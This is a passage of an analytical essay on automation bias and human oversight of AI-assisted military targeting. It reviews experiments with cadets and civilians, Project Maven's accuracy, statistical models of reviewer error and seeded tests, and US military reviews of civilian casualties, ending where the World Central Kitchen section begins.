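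The Navy had long relied more on human operators with Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, which can automate much the same tasks. Several sailors help identify an aircraft even when Aegis is in an automatic mode, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues conclude from the two systems' disasters that neither approach is fail-safe.

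### How 9,000 people responded to advice

The shootdowns cannot show how common automation bias is, because investigators looked only at decisions that ended badly. In an experiment, researchers can give wrong advice on purpose and count how many people follow it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants judged from a plane's shape whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They first completed five untimed practice rounds, learning after each answer whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the plane.

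In most test rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random. In the remaining rounds, participants got no advice and had to keep their first answer.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They did so more often when the plane was harder to identify and less often if they had done well during practice. They changed their answers most often after advice from a human when the adviser was supposedly well tested, but more often after advice from an AI when the adviser was still in training. The researchers suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to do better than a half-trained person.

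Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They combined people's familiarity with AI, experience of using it and answers to a short quiz into one score. People with the lowest scores changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after advice from an AI, compared with 25 per cent for those with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. The researchers see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

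The curve is limited evidence about automation bias because it combines changes made after right advice with changes made after wrong advice. The fall to 16 per cent could mean that knowledgeable people rejected more bad advice, more good advice or both. The upper end of the curve also depends on relatively few people. Three quarters of the scores were below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

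### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They call the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

The researchers counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the plane to check the advice against a printed guide.

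| Result | Cadets | Civilians | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice |
| The same, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds in which the AI was wrong |
| Did not change their answer after correct AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice |

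The first two rows describe the same kind of mistake. The percentages in the first row are lower because they are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right and no one could follow wrong advice. If the AI was wrong in about half of the 516 cadet rounds, the 20 errors occurred in about 258 rounds, a rate of close to 8 per cent. The same calculation gives about 18 per cent for civilians. The published figures of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent come from a statistical model that also accounts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of it. They are the better guide to what happens when the AI is wrong. On either measure, cadets made this mistake less than half as often as civilians.

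The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to interpret. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, which makes about 519 easier rounds with advice. The researchers counted 516, so they must have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who correctly chose "friendly" and kept that answer after the AI agreed would apparently count as having rejected correct advice.

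The size of the result supports the same conclusion. If the AI was right in about 258 rounds, the 229 supposed rejections would make up almost nine in ten of those rounds. Cadets had identified 77 per cent of the planes correctly during practice, so many of the 229 probably needed no correction.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. They also conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, but the counts do not support this if they include people who agreed with the AI from the start. For the same reason, the nearly equal rates of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent do not show that cadets and civilians distrusted the AI equally. A clearer measure would use only rounds in which the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right.

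### What the experiments leave out

The difference in following wrong advice is large enough to take seriously, but the two groups differed in more than military education. The civilians took the test in 2022, before many people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a plane's wings and tail does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but people's responses to AI advice may well have changed. The civilians also came from nine countries. The course director emailed 529 cadets, and 236 volunteered in return for a tiny amount of course credit.

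Nobody's life depended on the answers. The design also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after they had received advice. The study therefore provides no evidence about a case like Minab.

The advice was also wrong about half the time, which makes it far less reliable than a force would accept from a working system. In ten rounds of such advice, participants could not develop the complacency that comes from months of correct alerts. If Lyell and Coiera are right about consistently accurate automation, the experiment may underestimate how often an experienced operator would follow a rare mistake.

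Cadets also differ from serving targeting staff because they have not spent years under a commander who rewards speed. Their task, comparing a plane with a printed guide, is simpler than working out whether a building is still a depot. The researchers want the test repeated with sergeants, officers from other services and people later in their careers.

In the earlier survey, Horowitz and Kahn argued that ordinary adults could stand in for the military personnel who identify aircraft, because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ at the task. But the cadets did differ from the general public in the comparison, so results from the public may exaggerate how readily soldiers follow bad advice.

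### Whether training can fix the problem

Kahn and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that military education can reduce automation bias. West Point teaches every cadet about AI and about making decisions in combat. Cadets were more likely than civilians to see useful applications for AI, but on balance they disagreed that it is more accurate than people, while civilians on balance agreed. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the matched civilians changed theirs almost as often for one as for the other.

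But the researchers did not compare cadets before and after a course, so they did not test the effect of training. West Point also selects its students. In a statistical model that included both cadets and civilians, how much a person knew about AI did not predict whether that person followed wrong advice. The cadets' advantage might come from their general military training or from the kind of person who applies to the academy. An experiment that randomly assigned some cadets to a course and tested everyone afterwards would be a much better test of whether the course helps.

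The Army's attempt to retrain Patriot crews had modest results. After 2003 it taught them to question the system's classifications and increased oversight of the decision to fire. But when Hawley observed a test of upgraded software in 2006, crews were still making mistakes like those made in the war, including shooting down friendly aircraft. In 2017 he reported that such errors continued in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

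Hawley blames some of this on half-hearted reform. The Army had not substantially lengthened training, and it moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. He still recommends exposing crews to difficult cases and letting them learn when to trust the system. But he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone who must watch a nearly autonomous weapon for hours and then intervene within seconds. He considers it unreasonable to expect people to do this reliably.

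Others trace the problem to commanders and organisations. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says the main risk of military AI is how people use and over-rely on it. Commanders decide much of that use. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list time, resources and clear responsibilities among the conditions for effective oversight. They warn that an organisation can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Kahn and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that if staff are told in standing procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the results could be just as bad even if the operator is unbiased.

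Training and working conditions can both help explain these errors. In the easier rounds of the experiment, cadets could check the advice for themselves, and no superior was waiting for the answer. The crew that shot down the Tornado had very little time and no working signal from the aircraft. Training people to use an independent check can help only if they have the equipment and time to make one.

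The pessimistic view is therefore strongest for air defence, where the incoming missile limits how long operators have to decide. Training should help more with planned strikes on buildings, if commanders leave staff enough time to consult a second source.

The evidence that orders for speed produce deference is also limited. The Patriot shootdowns involved a single weapon system whose crews were both hurried and poorly trained, so the effects of hurry and poor training cannot be separated. The experiments do not isolate the effect of such orders either. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants had less time but also saw less of the plane, and nobody ordered them to be quick.

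Kahn and colleagues suggest using teams in a laboratory to study the effect of procedures. Researchers could give trained and untrained teams the same recommendations, tell some teams to clear as many targets as possible and others to avoid mistakes, and count how often the teams follow wrong advice or reject right advice. If the trained teams lost their advantage when told to hurry, a force would have to limit the pace of approvals as well as improve its training.

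## How many errors a human check catches, and how to measure it

Researchers could count the cadets' mistakes because they knew which planes were friendly. A headquarters does not know which of its proposed targets are wrong, so it needs another way to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

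Supporters of AI targeting often claim that it will reduce mistakes. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, a member of the project's team argues that using AI on drone cameras earlier would have saved the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021. A Google engineer who opposed the project objected, "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." A force would have to measure errors with and without the software to settle such a dispute.

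### The share of approved targets that are wrong

Let e be the error rate among nominations, m the chance that a reviewer approves a wrong one, and a the chance that the reviewer approves a right one. The share of approved targets that are wrong is then:

em / (em + (1 − e)a)

Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 nominations, with e = 0.10 and a = 0.95. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real force. Then 100 nominations are wrong and 900 are right, and the reviewer approves 855 of the right ones. If m = 0.5, the reviewer also approves 50 of the wrong ones, so 50 of the 905 approved targets are wrong, or 5.5 per cent. The check nearly halves the error rate, but the reviewer also rejects 45 lawful targets.

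Now suppose the reviewer relies on the same faulty data that produced the wrong nominations, as happened at Minab. A school listed as a naval facility then looks like any other naval facility, and m rises to 0.95. The reviewer approves 95 wrong targets and 855 right ones, so the share of wrong targets stays at 10 per cent. The 50 rejections may look like careful work, but the reviewer is no more likely to reject a wrong target than a right one.

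Equivalently, the odds that an approved target is wrong equal the odds that a nomination is wrong, multiplied by m/a. A reviewer who becomes stricter about everything lowers m and a by the same proportion, so there are fewer strikes and fewer wrong ones, but the share of approved targets that are wrong stays the same. To lower that share, the reviewer needs information that distinguishes wrong targets from right ones.

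The number of wrong targets can also grow while their share of all approved targets stays the same. If faster software lets a force approve 9,050 targets instead of 905 and the share stays at 5.5 per cent, the number of wrong targets rises from 50 to 500.

### Published accuracy figures for Maven

The public figures for Maven mostly measure how well its image-recognition models label objects. In combat trials in the Middle East in late 2017, the software's accuracy at identifying people, cars and types of building rose from about 60 per cent after a few days to about 80 per cent after just over a week and several updates, according to UAS Vision. Kraus writes that more than half of its detections were wrong in Somalia, where US forces also received early versions.

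Accuracy also varied by location. Models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book. Long after the United States began using Maven to help Ukraine in 2022, the software produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, it would produce 9,000 false detections in an area 30 kilometres by 30 kilometres.

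In tests reported by Bloomberg in February 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 per cent of the time, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Maven has probably improved since then. The CSIS analysts write that it performs dramatically better than in the exercises of 2023 and 2024, though they give no newer accuracy rate. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's image models, has drawn up formal criteria for accuracy and reliability and accredited two models, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*.

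None of these percentages can be used as e. A 60 per cent success rate may count objects that the software missed, which never become nominations, and analysts discard many false detections before anyone proposes a target. If 40 per cent of nominations were wrong, 26 per cent of the targets approved by the reviewer in the first example, with m = 0.5, would be wrong.

Software can also label an object correctly when attacking it would be a mistake. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said the vehicle was carrying him and two friends home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The US military rejected the survivor's claim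 and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the strike killed civilians.

Shabibi's investigation found no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. It looked at Somalia, where US forces introduced the software in December 2017. A rise in civilian deaths after that date does not show that Maven was the cause, because the United States was also carrying out more strikes there under looser rules. According to the longer version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms is still classified, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without the algorithms.

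### How much time a reviewer has

If a force strikes 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as US forces did at the start of the war with Iran, a single reviewer working without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. This figure is useful for comparing the demands of different strike rates. It does not estimate how long anyone spent on the school in Minab, because staff prepared many of the targets beforehand and shared the work.

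Bateman and Manson (2026) report in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* that US forces had struck about 6,000 targets after ten days. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* gives a total of more than 13,000 by 9 April. GZERO Media (2026) reports that large language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000.

| Tempo | Time per target, one reviewer | Time per target, 20 reviewers |
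|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in the first 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 6,000 in ten days | 2.4 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 13,000 in 41 days | 4.5 minutes | 91 minutes |
| 5,000 a day (reported capacity) | 17 seconds | 6 minutes |

The last column assumes that 20 people are always on duty and divide the targets between them, which requires 40 people working 12-hour shifts. Twenty-nine minutes is enough time to look at a recent satellite image and search for a school's website, which nobody could do reliably in 86 seconds.

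Adding reviewers gives no more time to a commander who must personally approve every target. That commander still has 86 seconds for each.

A force could instead use the extra staff to review every target twice and require both reviewers to approve it. If the reviewers make mistakes independently, with m = 0.5 and a = 0.95 for each, they would approve 25 wrong targets and about 812 right ones, so 3 per cent of approved targets would be wrong. If both rely on the same faulty data, that share could stay at 10 per cent. With a fixed number of staff, double review also halves the time each reviewer can spend on a target.

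Software can help with some checks. *Point, click, destroy* reports that just before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view, and that Maven later found the shepherd in the same video in less than a second. This is one favourable example, but speed matters when the task is to spot a person in a video. Checking whether a building is still a depot requires other information.

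Reviewers who are short of time have to choose what to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), workshop participants had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops were about how people experienced the task, so they are not evidence of how many errors each approach catches.

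Concentrating on doubtful targets makes sense only if somebody can tell which ones are doubtful. The Minab entry looked settled to many of the people who handled it. The confidence that software reports can also mislead. An Air Force official described a targeting algorithm that was right 25 per cent of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Reviewers should therefore also check some randomly chosen targets that neither people nor software have questioned.

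### Why people miss rare errors

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment led by Jeremy Wolfe, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. When people rarely find anything, they tend to stop searching sooner and to demand stronger evidence before reporting a find.

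Some of these misses may be slips of the hand. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that the effect largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer. Wolfe's laboratory later found that people still missed rare items in harder searches, even when they could correct their answers.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported in 2013 that radiologists missed about 30 per cent of cancers in test cases added to their normal screening work, where cancer is rare. They missed about 12 per cent when they read the same cases in a set where half had cancer.

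In target review, the rare item is a wrong nomination. So m may well rise as better software reduces e, just as operators of reliable machines tend to miss more of the rare errors. These experiments don't directly show how large the effect would be in target review, because checking a target also involves reading files and asking questions. But a training exercise in which half the targets are wrong will probably make reviewers look better than they are in ordinary work.

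### Testing reviewers with known false cases

Airports can measure m during real work with threat image projection, a seeded test, which places known false cases among real ones. Software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener reports the item or clears the bag, a message shows that the item was a test and whether the screener caught it. The software records each catch and miss, so managers can compare screeners, shifts and types of threat.

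The tests also make threats appear on the screen more often, which may help screeners stay alert. But screeners can learn to recognise pictures they have seen before, or notice that an added object looks slightly unnatural. The airport therefore needs a large and changing collection of images.

A seeded test of target review would need whole case files. For example, the file for a working school could include an old database entry that describes it as a depot. The reviewer would also need a fair chance to find the error, perhaps through a recent image or a public map. If every available source repeated the false entry, a miss would show that the sources were inadequate and would be no reason to blame the reviewer.

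Safety is the hardest part, because a false target that escapes from the test could lead to a real strike, while an imaginary gun in a bag harms no one. Testers would have to use invented locations or places that the weapons system cannot accept as targets, and automatically block every test file before it could become an order. A force could start with exercises and copies of its working system, although people may be more careful when they know they are in an exercise.

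The testers should also include targets known to be correct. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything, and the force would learn m without learning a. Someone outside the reviewers' chain of command should choose the cases and keep the answers secret.

Small tests give uncertain results. If a reviewer approves 10 of 20 false targets, the estimate of m is 50 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 27 to 73 per cent. If the reviewer approves 50 of 100, the interval narrows to about 40 to 60 per cent. A headquarters might have to combine results from several teams or months to get a sample that large. Even a large test covers only the kinds of mistake that its designers thought of, and it cannot measure how many real nominations are wrong.

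### Approval rates, review times and override counts

A targeting system could easily count how many nominations reviewers approve, how long they take and how often they overrule the machine. Each number is informative, but none measures how many errors the reviewers catch.

In the worked example, the reviewer with m = 0.5 approves 90.5 per cent of all nominations. A reviewer who rejected 9.5 per cent at random would have the same approval rate, but 10 per cent of the approved targets would be wrong instead of 5.5 per cent. An approval rate close to 100 per cent might mean that reviewers are approving targets without properly checking them, or that analysts have already removed the bad ones. A sudden rise in the approval rate when the tempo doubles is more informative, because the targets are unlikely to have improved so quickly. If commanders demand a lower approval rate, analysts can add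 a few weak nominations for reviewers to reject.

Very short review times can show that a check did not take place, because nobody can open a file, compare two images and read the sources in five seconds. According to GZERO Media, Manson described an Army targeting specialist who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. A short review does not prove that the decision was wrong, since an expert may need only a second to recognise a tank in an open field. Long review times are weaker evidence that a check did take place, because a reviewer may leave a file open while doing something else. If the software imposes a minimum time, reviewers can wait until the button becomes active without checking anything.

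Override counts show that reviewers sometimes disagree with the machine. But the count falls both when the software improves and when reviewers stop checking its nominations. Overrides can also be wrong. The reviewer with m = 0.5 rejects 95 nominations, 45 of which are lawful targets. A quota for overrides would encourage more needless rejections.

Manson told Hendrix (2026) in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the military would have to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. Source counts are a useful addition to review times, provided that three reports copied from one database entry count as one source.

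Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Their most demanding standard requires people and AI together to perform better than either alone. To test this, a force would give the same cases to analysts alone, to the software alone and to analysts using the software. The 2024 figures of 60 and 84 per cent compare Maven with analysts but do not measure how well analysts perform with Maven's help.

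### How many strikes to investigate

A force can estimate the final share of wrong targets by investigating a random sample of its strikes. If investigators find no errors in n strikes, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n strikes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n.

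If 30 investigations find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. With 100 investigations the upper limit is 3 per cent, and with 300 it is 1 per cent. If 5.5 per cent of targets were wrong, investigators who examined 20 strikes would still find no errors about a third of the time. They would need around 55 investigations without an error to rule out a rate that high. If they found one error, the upper limit would rise to about 4.7 divided by the number of investigations.

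The rule holds only if investigators choose the strikes at random and would recognise any error. If they detect only half the errors, the limit doubles to about 6/n. Strikes that nobody has complained about cannot be counted as investigated and found free of error. Ten targets from one outdated database provide less information than ten unrelated ones, because a single fault may affect them all. A low error rate among strikes on tanks in the desert is no evidence about strikes on houses, so a force should sample different kinds of strike separately.

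### Judging first and auditing agreements

One way to lower m is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. In a 2021 experiment on choosing food ingredients, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing explanations did. But participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so hurried staff might try to bypass them.

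When Maven finds a target, the reviewer may not know the place exists until the software points to it. The software could still hide its label, show the location and a recent image, and ask the reviewer what the building is. It could also include ordinary buildings, so that the question itself would not suggest a target. The reviewer must not read the database description first, because someone who has read "naval facility" will probably repeat it, even when judging independently of the AI.

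An early judgement can also become hard to give up, as it did for the crews in the Uruzgan and Kunduz strikes. If the reviewer and the software disagree, a third person with another source should decide. Otherwise the reviewer may defer to the software at the second step, or dismiss a correct warning.

Examining only overrides misses mistaken approvals, because in those cases the reviewer and the machine agree. Managers naturally focus on overrides, since a disagreement means one of the two must be wrong. In the worked example, auditors who looked only at the 95 rejected nominations would find the 45 lawful targets among them but none of the 50 mistaken approvals. A random sample of 100 approvals would contain five or six wrong targets on average, and auditors with independent, accurate information would almost certainly find at least one.

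Auditors can examine a sample of approvals for planned targets while there is still time to cancel the attacks. If they find a school listed as a depot, they should also search for other targets that came from the same source or that the same team last checked years ago.

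## What post-strike reviews find and miss

The US military starts most reviews when somebody reports that a strike hurt civilians. Auditing a random sample of strikes instead would show a force how often its checks fail. Reviews range from a desk check of a news story to a formal investigation, and most end long before the formal stage.

### From damage assessment to investigation

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that often works for the Pentagon, studied the process at Congress's request. The table follows the rules of Centcom and its task force against Islamic State, as described in *Geographic Combatant Command Procedures for Civilian Casualty Assessments* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022).

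| Stage | Who does it | Evidence | What can end it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage assessment | Intelligence analysts | Imagery, strike video, the forecast made before the strike | No sign of harm to civilians |
| Screening | The command's civilian casualty team | The reported date, time and place; strike records | No matching strike, too little detail, or a strike by a local partner |
| Credibility assessment | An officer from the command that approved the strike, with a legal adviser | Video, chat logs, strike records, outside reports | A finding that the strike probably harmed no civilians |
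| Investigation | Someone appointed by a commander | Documents, interviews, sometimes a site visit | A commander's decision not to order one |

Since 2019, analysts have been required to look for damage outside the target. But *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), RAND's main study, found that analysts generally assessed whether the attack had achieved its military aim, then moved on to the next target unless someone reported civilian harm.

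A report passes the credibility assessment if it is "more likely than not" that the strike killed or injured civilians. Deciding whether anyone was to blame is left to an investigation, which can also look for causes. Before about 2014, investigations were the military's main way of examining civilian deaths, and several commanders in Afghanistan required one for every possible case. The military introduced credibility assessments during the war against Islamic State because they were quicker and many reports were arriving. RAND concluded that commanders then relied on them for most incidents and learned less about why strikes had gone wrong.

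The people who carried out a strike often helped review it. In Afghanistan, until 2019, a board of 10 to 15 people, most of them from the unit responsible for the strike, examined each report. One official told RAND that people who had helped identify a target were more likely to believe that no civilians had died. From 2019, the command gave the job to someone who had taken no part in the operation.

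A Pentagon instruction of December 2023 made it a general rule that nobody may assess a strike they were directly involved in, according to the Pentagon's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*. If a report of civilian casualties lacks a date or location, the assessment team should also try to obtain the missing information where practicable.

### What 1,311 Pentagon assessments recorded

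In December 2021, The New York Times published articles by the journalist Azmat Khan on how the older system worked in practice. The articles are on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for the newspaper. The Times used information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the 1,311 reports credible.

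Khan then compared the files with what people on the ground had seen. Between late 2016 and June 2021, the newspaper's reporters visited the sites of 60 incidents that the military had judged credible and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. In 35 of the credible cases, they found the exact point of impact and people who had survived or witnessed the strike. The reporters examined the wreckage and checked names against death certificates, identity papers and hospital records.

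Military assessors had visited a site in one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. They usually relied on video, often very short. After a January 2017 strike killed 16 civilians in the Zerai district of Mosul, assessors watched 82 seconds of footage, saw no dead civilians and rejected the report. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of questions from the Times.

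The military closed most of the rejected cases without reviewing the video. It closed about a quarter of them because the report lacked details such as a location, and more than half because its logs showed no matching strike or too many possible matches. In one case, an officer searched for a strike on a funeral by checking the logs for the nearest cemetery. But the mourners had been sitting outside the dead man's family home, where Khan found that 11 people had died. A video attached to the original reports showed the entrance to a house.

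None of the 1,311 files contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action. One mentioned a "possible violation" of the rules of engagement involving the procedure for identifying a target. Credibility assessments do not judge blame, so the lack of such findings does not show that every strike was blameless. A full investigation could have judged blame, but the assessors recommended one in fewer than 12 per cent of the credible cases, or at most 25 of the 216. Captain Bill Urban, Centcom's spokesman, told the Times that an honest mistake based on the best available information is not in itself a reason for discipline.

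Assessors could also record a correct warning and still approve of how the strike was handled. In March 2016 the military planned to bomb a suspected chemical-weapons plant in Mosul. Surveillance video showed ten children playing there, and an official from the US Agency for International Development warned that they and their families probably lived at or near the site. Military officials overruled the objection, and the strike killed 21 people at a family dinner. The assessors noted the warning but wrote that intelligence had shown no pattern of civilian life at the target. They found that the strike "fully complied" with the law of war but recommended investigating how staff had developed the target.

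### Misidentification in the files and on the ground

According to the Pentagon's files, misidentification played a part in 4 per cent of cases. At the sites the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries.

The two figures describe different groups of strikes, and the ground sample is small. If the 17 per cent refers to the 35 cases with witnesses, it represents six incidents, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 33 per cent. Even the lower end is twice the share in the files, but the reporters did not choose their sites at random, so another selection could have given a different result.

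The files probably undercount these mistakes. The military may record a civilian it mistook for a fighter as a dead enemy, as at Baghuz, and an assessor who has only the strike team's video and intelligence is unlikely to correct the error. Larry Lewis, who also worked on the RAND study, made a similar argument with a colleague in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 Joint Chiefs of Staff study. They wrote that with few troops on the ground, "a systematic undercounting of misidentifications" was to be expected.

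Other causes follow the same pattern. In more than half of the credible cases in the files, people entered the target area after the weapon had been fired, which a camera can record. Failure to notice civilians already there was a factor in about a fifth of the cases in the files, compared with 37 per cent of the credible cases that the Times visited. Many of these civilians were indoors or under awnings and trees.

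Internal reviews can find misidentification when reviewers re-examine the original intelligence. In November 2016, a special operations task force bombed a supposed explosives factory north of Raqqa, Syria, after seeing white bags that it took for ammonium nitrate. Online reports of nine civilian deaths led to a review, which contradicted nearly all the original intelligence. The compound was probably a cotton gin, and the bags probably held cotton. Without the online reports, the military might have continued to count the strike as a success.

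### Video, site visits and witnesses

RAND cites a study of US operations in Afghanistan in 2010 in which ground investigators found civilian casualties in 21 cases. Earlier assessments based on aerial video had missed the casualties in 19 of those cases.

With a miss rate that high, a video without bodies is weak evidence that nobody died. Suppose an outside report of casualties is 60 per cent likely to be true before anyone watches the footage. If footage fails to show real casualties 19 times out of 21, seeing none lowers the probability only to about 58 per cent. Defense officials told RAND they interpret "more likely than not" as 51 per cent, so the report should still meet that standard.

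Post-strike review often failed in practice. McNerney and colleagues found that when a strike had hit a building, assessors tended to require positive proof from military sources that civilians had died. In March 2017, US forces bombed a school near Raqqa that they believed Islamic State was using. The military rejected the first reports of civilian deaths because it had no images to confirm them. Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission later interviewed people in the area and established that civilians had been living in the school. After Human Rights Watch passed on its evidence, the military reclassified the reports as credible.

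Outside reports matter most for the deadliest strikes. Military sources helped to identify 168 of the 191 confirmed incidents in the war against Islamic State, but outside reports accounted for 58 per cent of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. RAND attributes this to military cameras being good at detecting one or two people in the open or in a vehicle, but poor at detecting a family under a collapsed roof.

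Formal investigators also usually did not visit the strike site. *In Search of Answers*, a report by the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an advocacy group, and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, analysed 228 US military investigations from Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators visited the site in 16 per cent of cases and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 per cent, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020). The investigators regularly interviewed military witnesses.

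These rates are still far higher than in the Times's 1,311 files, which showed one visit and two sets of interviews. This is partly because the Columbia and CIVIC researchers studied full investigations, many of them from wars in which the United States had large ground forces. Site visits were useful when the military made them. After a strike on two snipers in Mosul in March 2017, an American team inspected the site twice and found that more than 100 civilians had been sheltering on the lower floors of the building.

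Even a thorough investigation may not help the next crew. RAND found that legal offices kept the reports and restricted who could read them, and that people involved in a strike usually did not see the results. Investigators also tended to treat each case as a separate event. The Kunduz hospital inquiry, for example, did not consider earlier strikes with many of the same causes.

### The case for secrecy and self-investigation

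The Pentagon argues that it has evidence nobody else can use, including plans, strike records and intelligence. The Department of War's 2025 casualty report describes information from journalists and non-governmental organisations as valuable but sometimes incomplete or wrong. A monitoring group may know that a house collapsed without knowing whose bomb hit it. Publishing the full file could also reveal an informant or how well a drone's cameras work. Urban told the Times that investigators may be unable to enter hostile territory.

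Another argument for internal reviews is that officers may speak more freely to a colleague who wants to fix a procedure than to an outsider who may publish what they say. Most civilian deaths caused by US forces are accidental or legally permitted, according to RAND, yet military personnel were apprehensive about investigations because some had led to discipline.

These are good reasons to keep some evidence classified and to employ investigators with security clearance, but not to let a unit judge its own strike. One special operations unit took a single paragraph to dismiss a report of as many as nine deaths near Raqqa, stating that it had reviewed its strikes and found no evidence. An analyst who captured strike imagery told the Times that superiors who knew they had hit a bad target would have the cameras "look somewhere else." CIVIC (2023) calls for investigations of serious violations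 to be independent, impartial, thorough, prompt and transparent.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing the conclusions. Shiel raised this objection to the two-page public summary of the Baghuz review. Even if the military cannot reveal an intelligence source, it could still publish which records the investigators examined, whom they interviewed and why they rejected a witness's account.

For Syria in 2019, the Pentagon counted 21 civilian deaths, while Airwars, a British monitoring group, counted between 490 and 1,118. *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes* (Tritten, 2022) reports that Michael McNerney, the RAND study's lead author, called Airwars' procedures "very rigorous" and the military's "flawed by comparison". Neither side had all the evidence, since Airwars could not see the strike logs and the Pentagon rarely spoke to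 witnesses.

### The World Central Kitchen inquiry

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones fired on three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, a food charity, as they drove along the coast of Gaza, killing seven aid workers. On 5 April, the Israeli military published the findings of an inquiry into the strikes.

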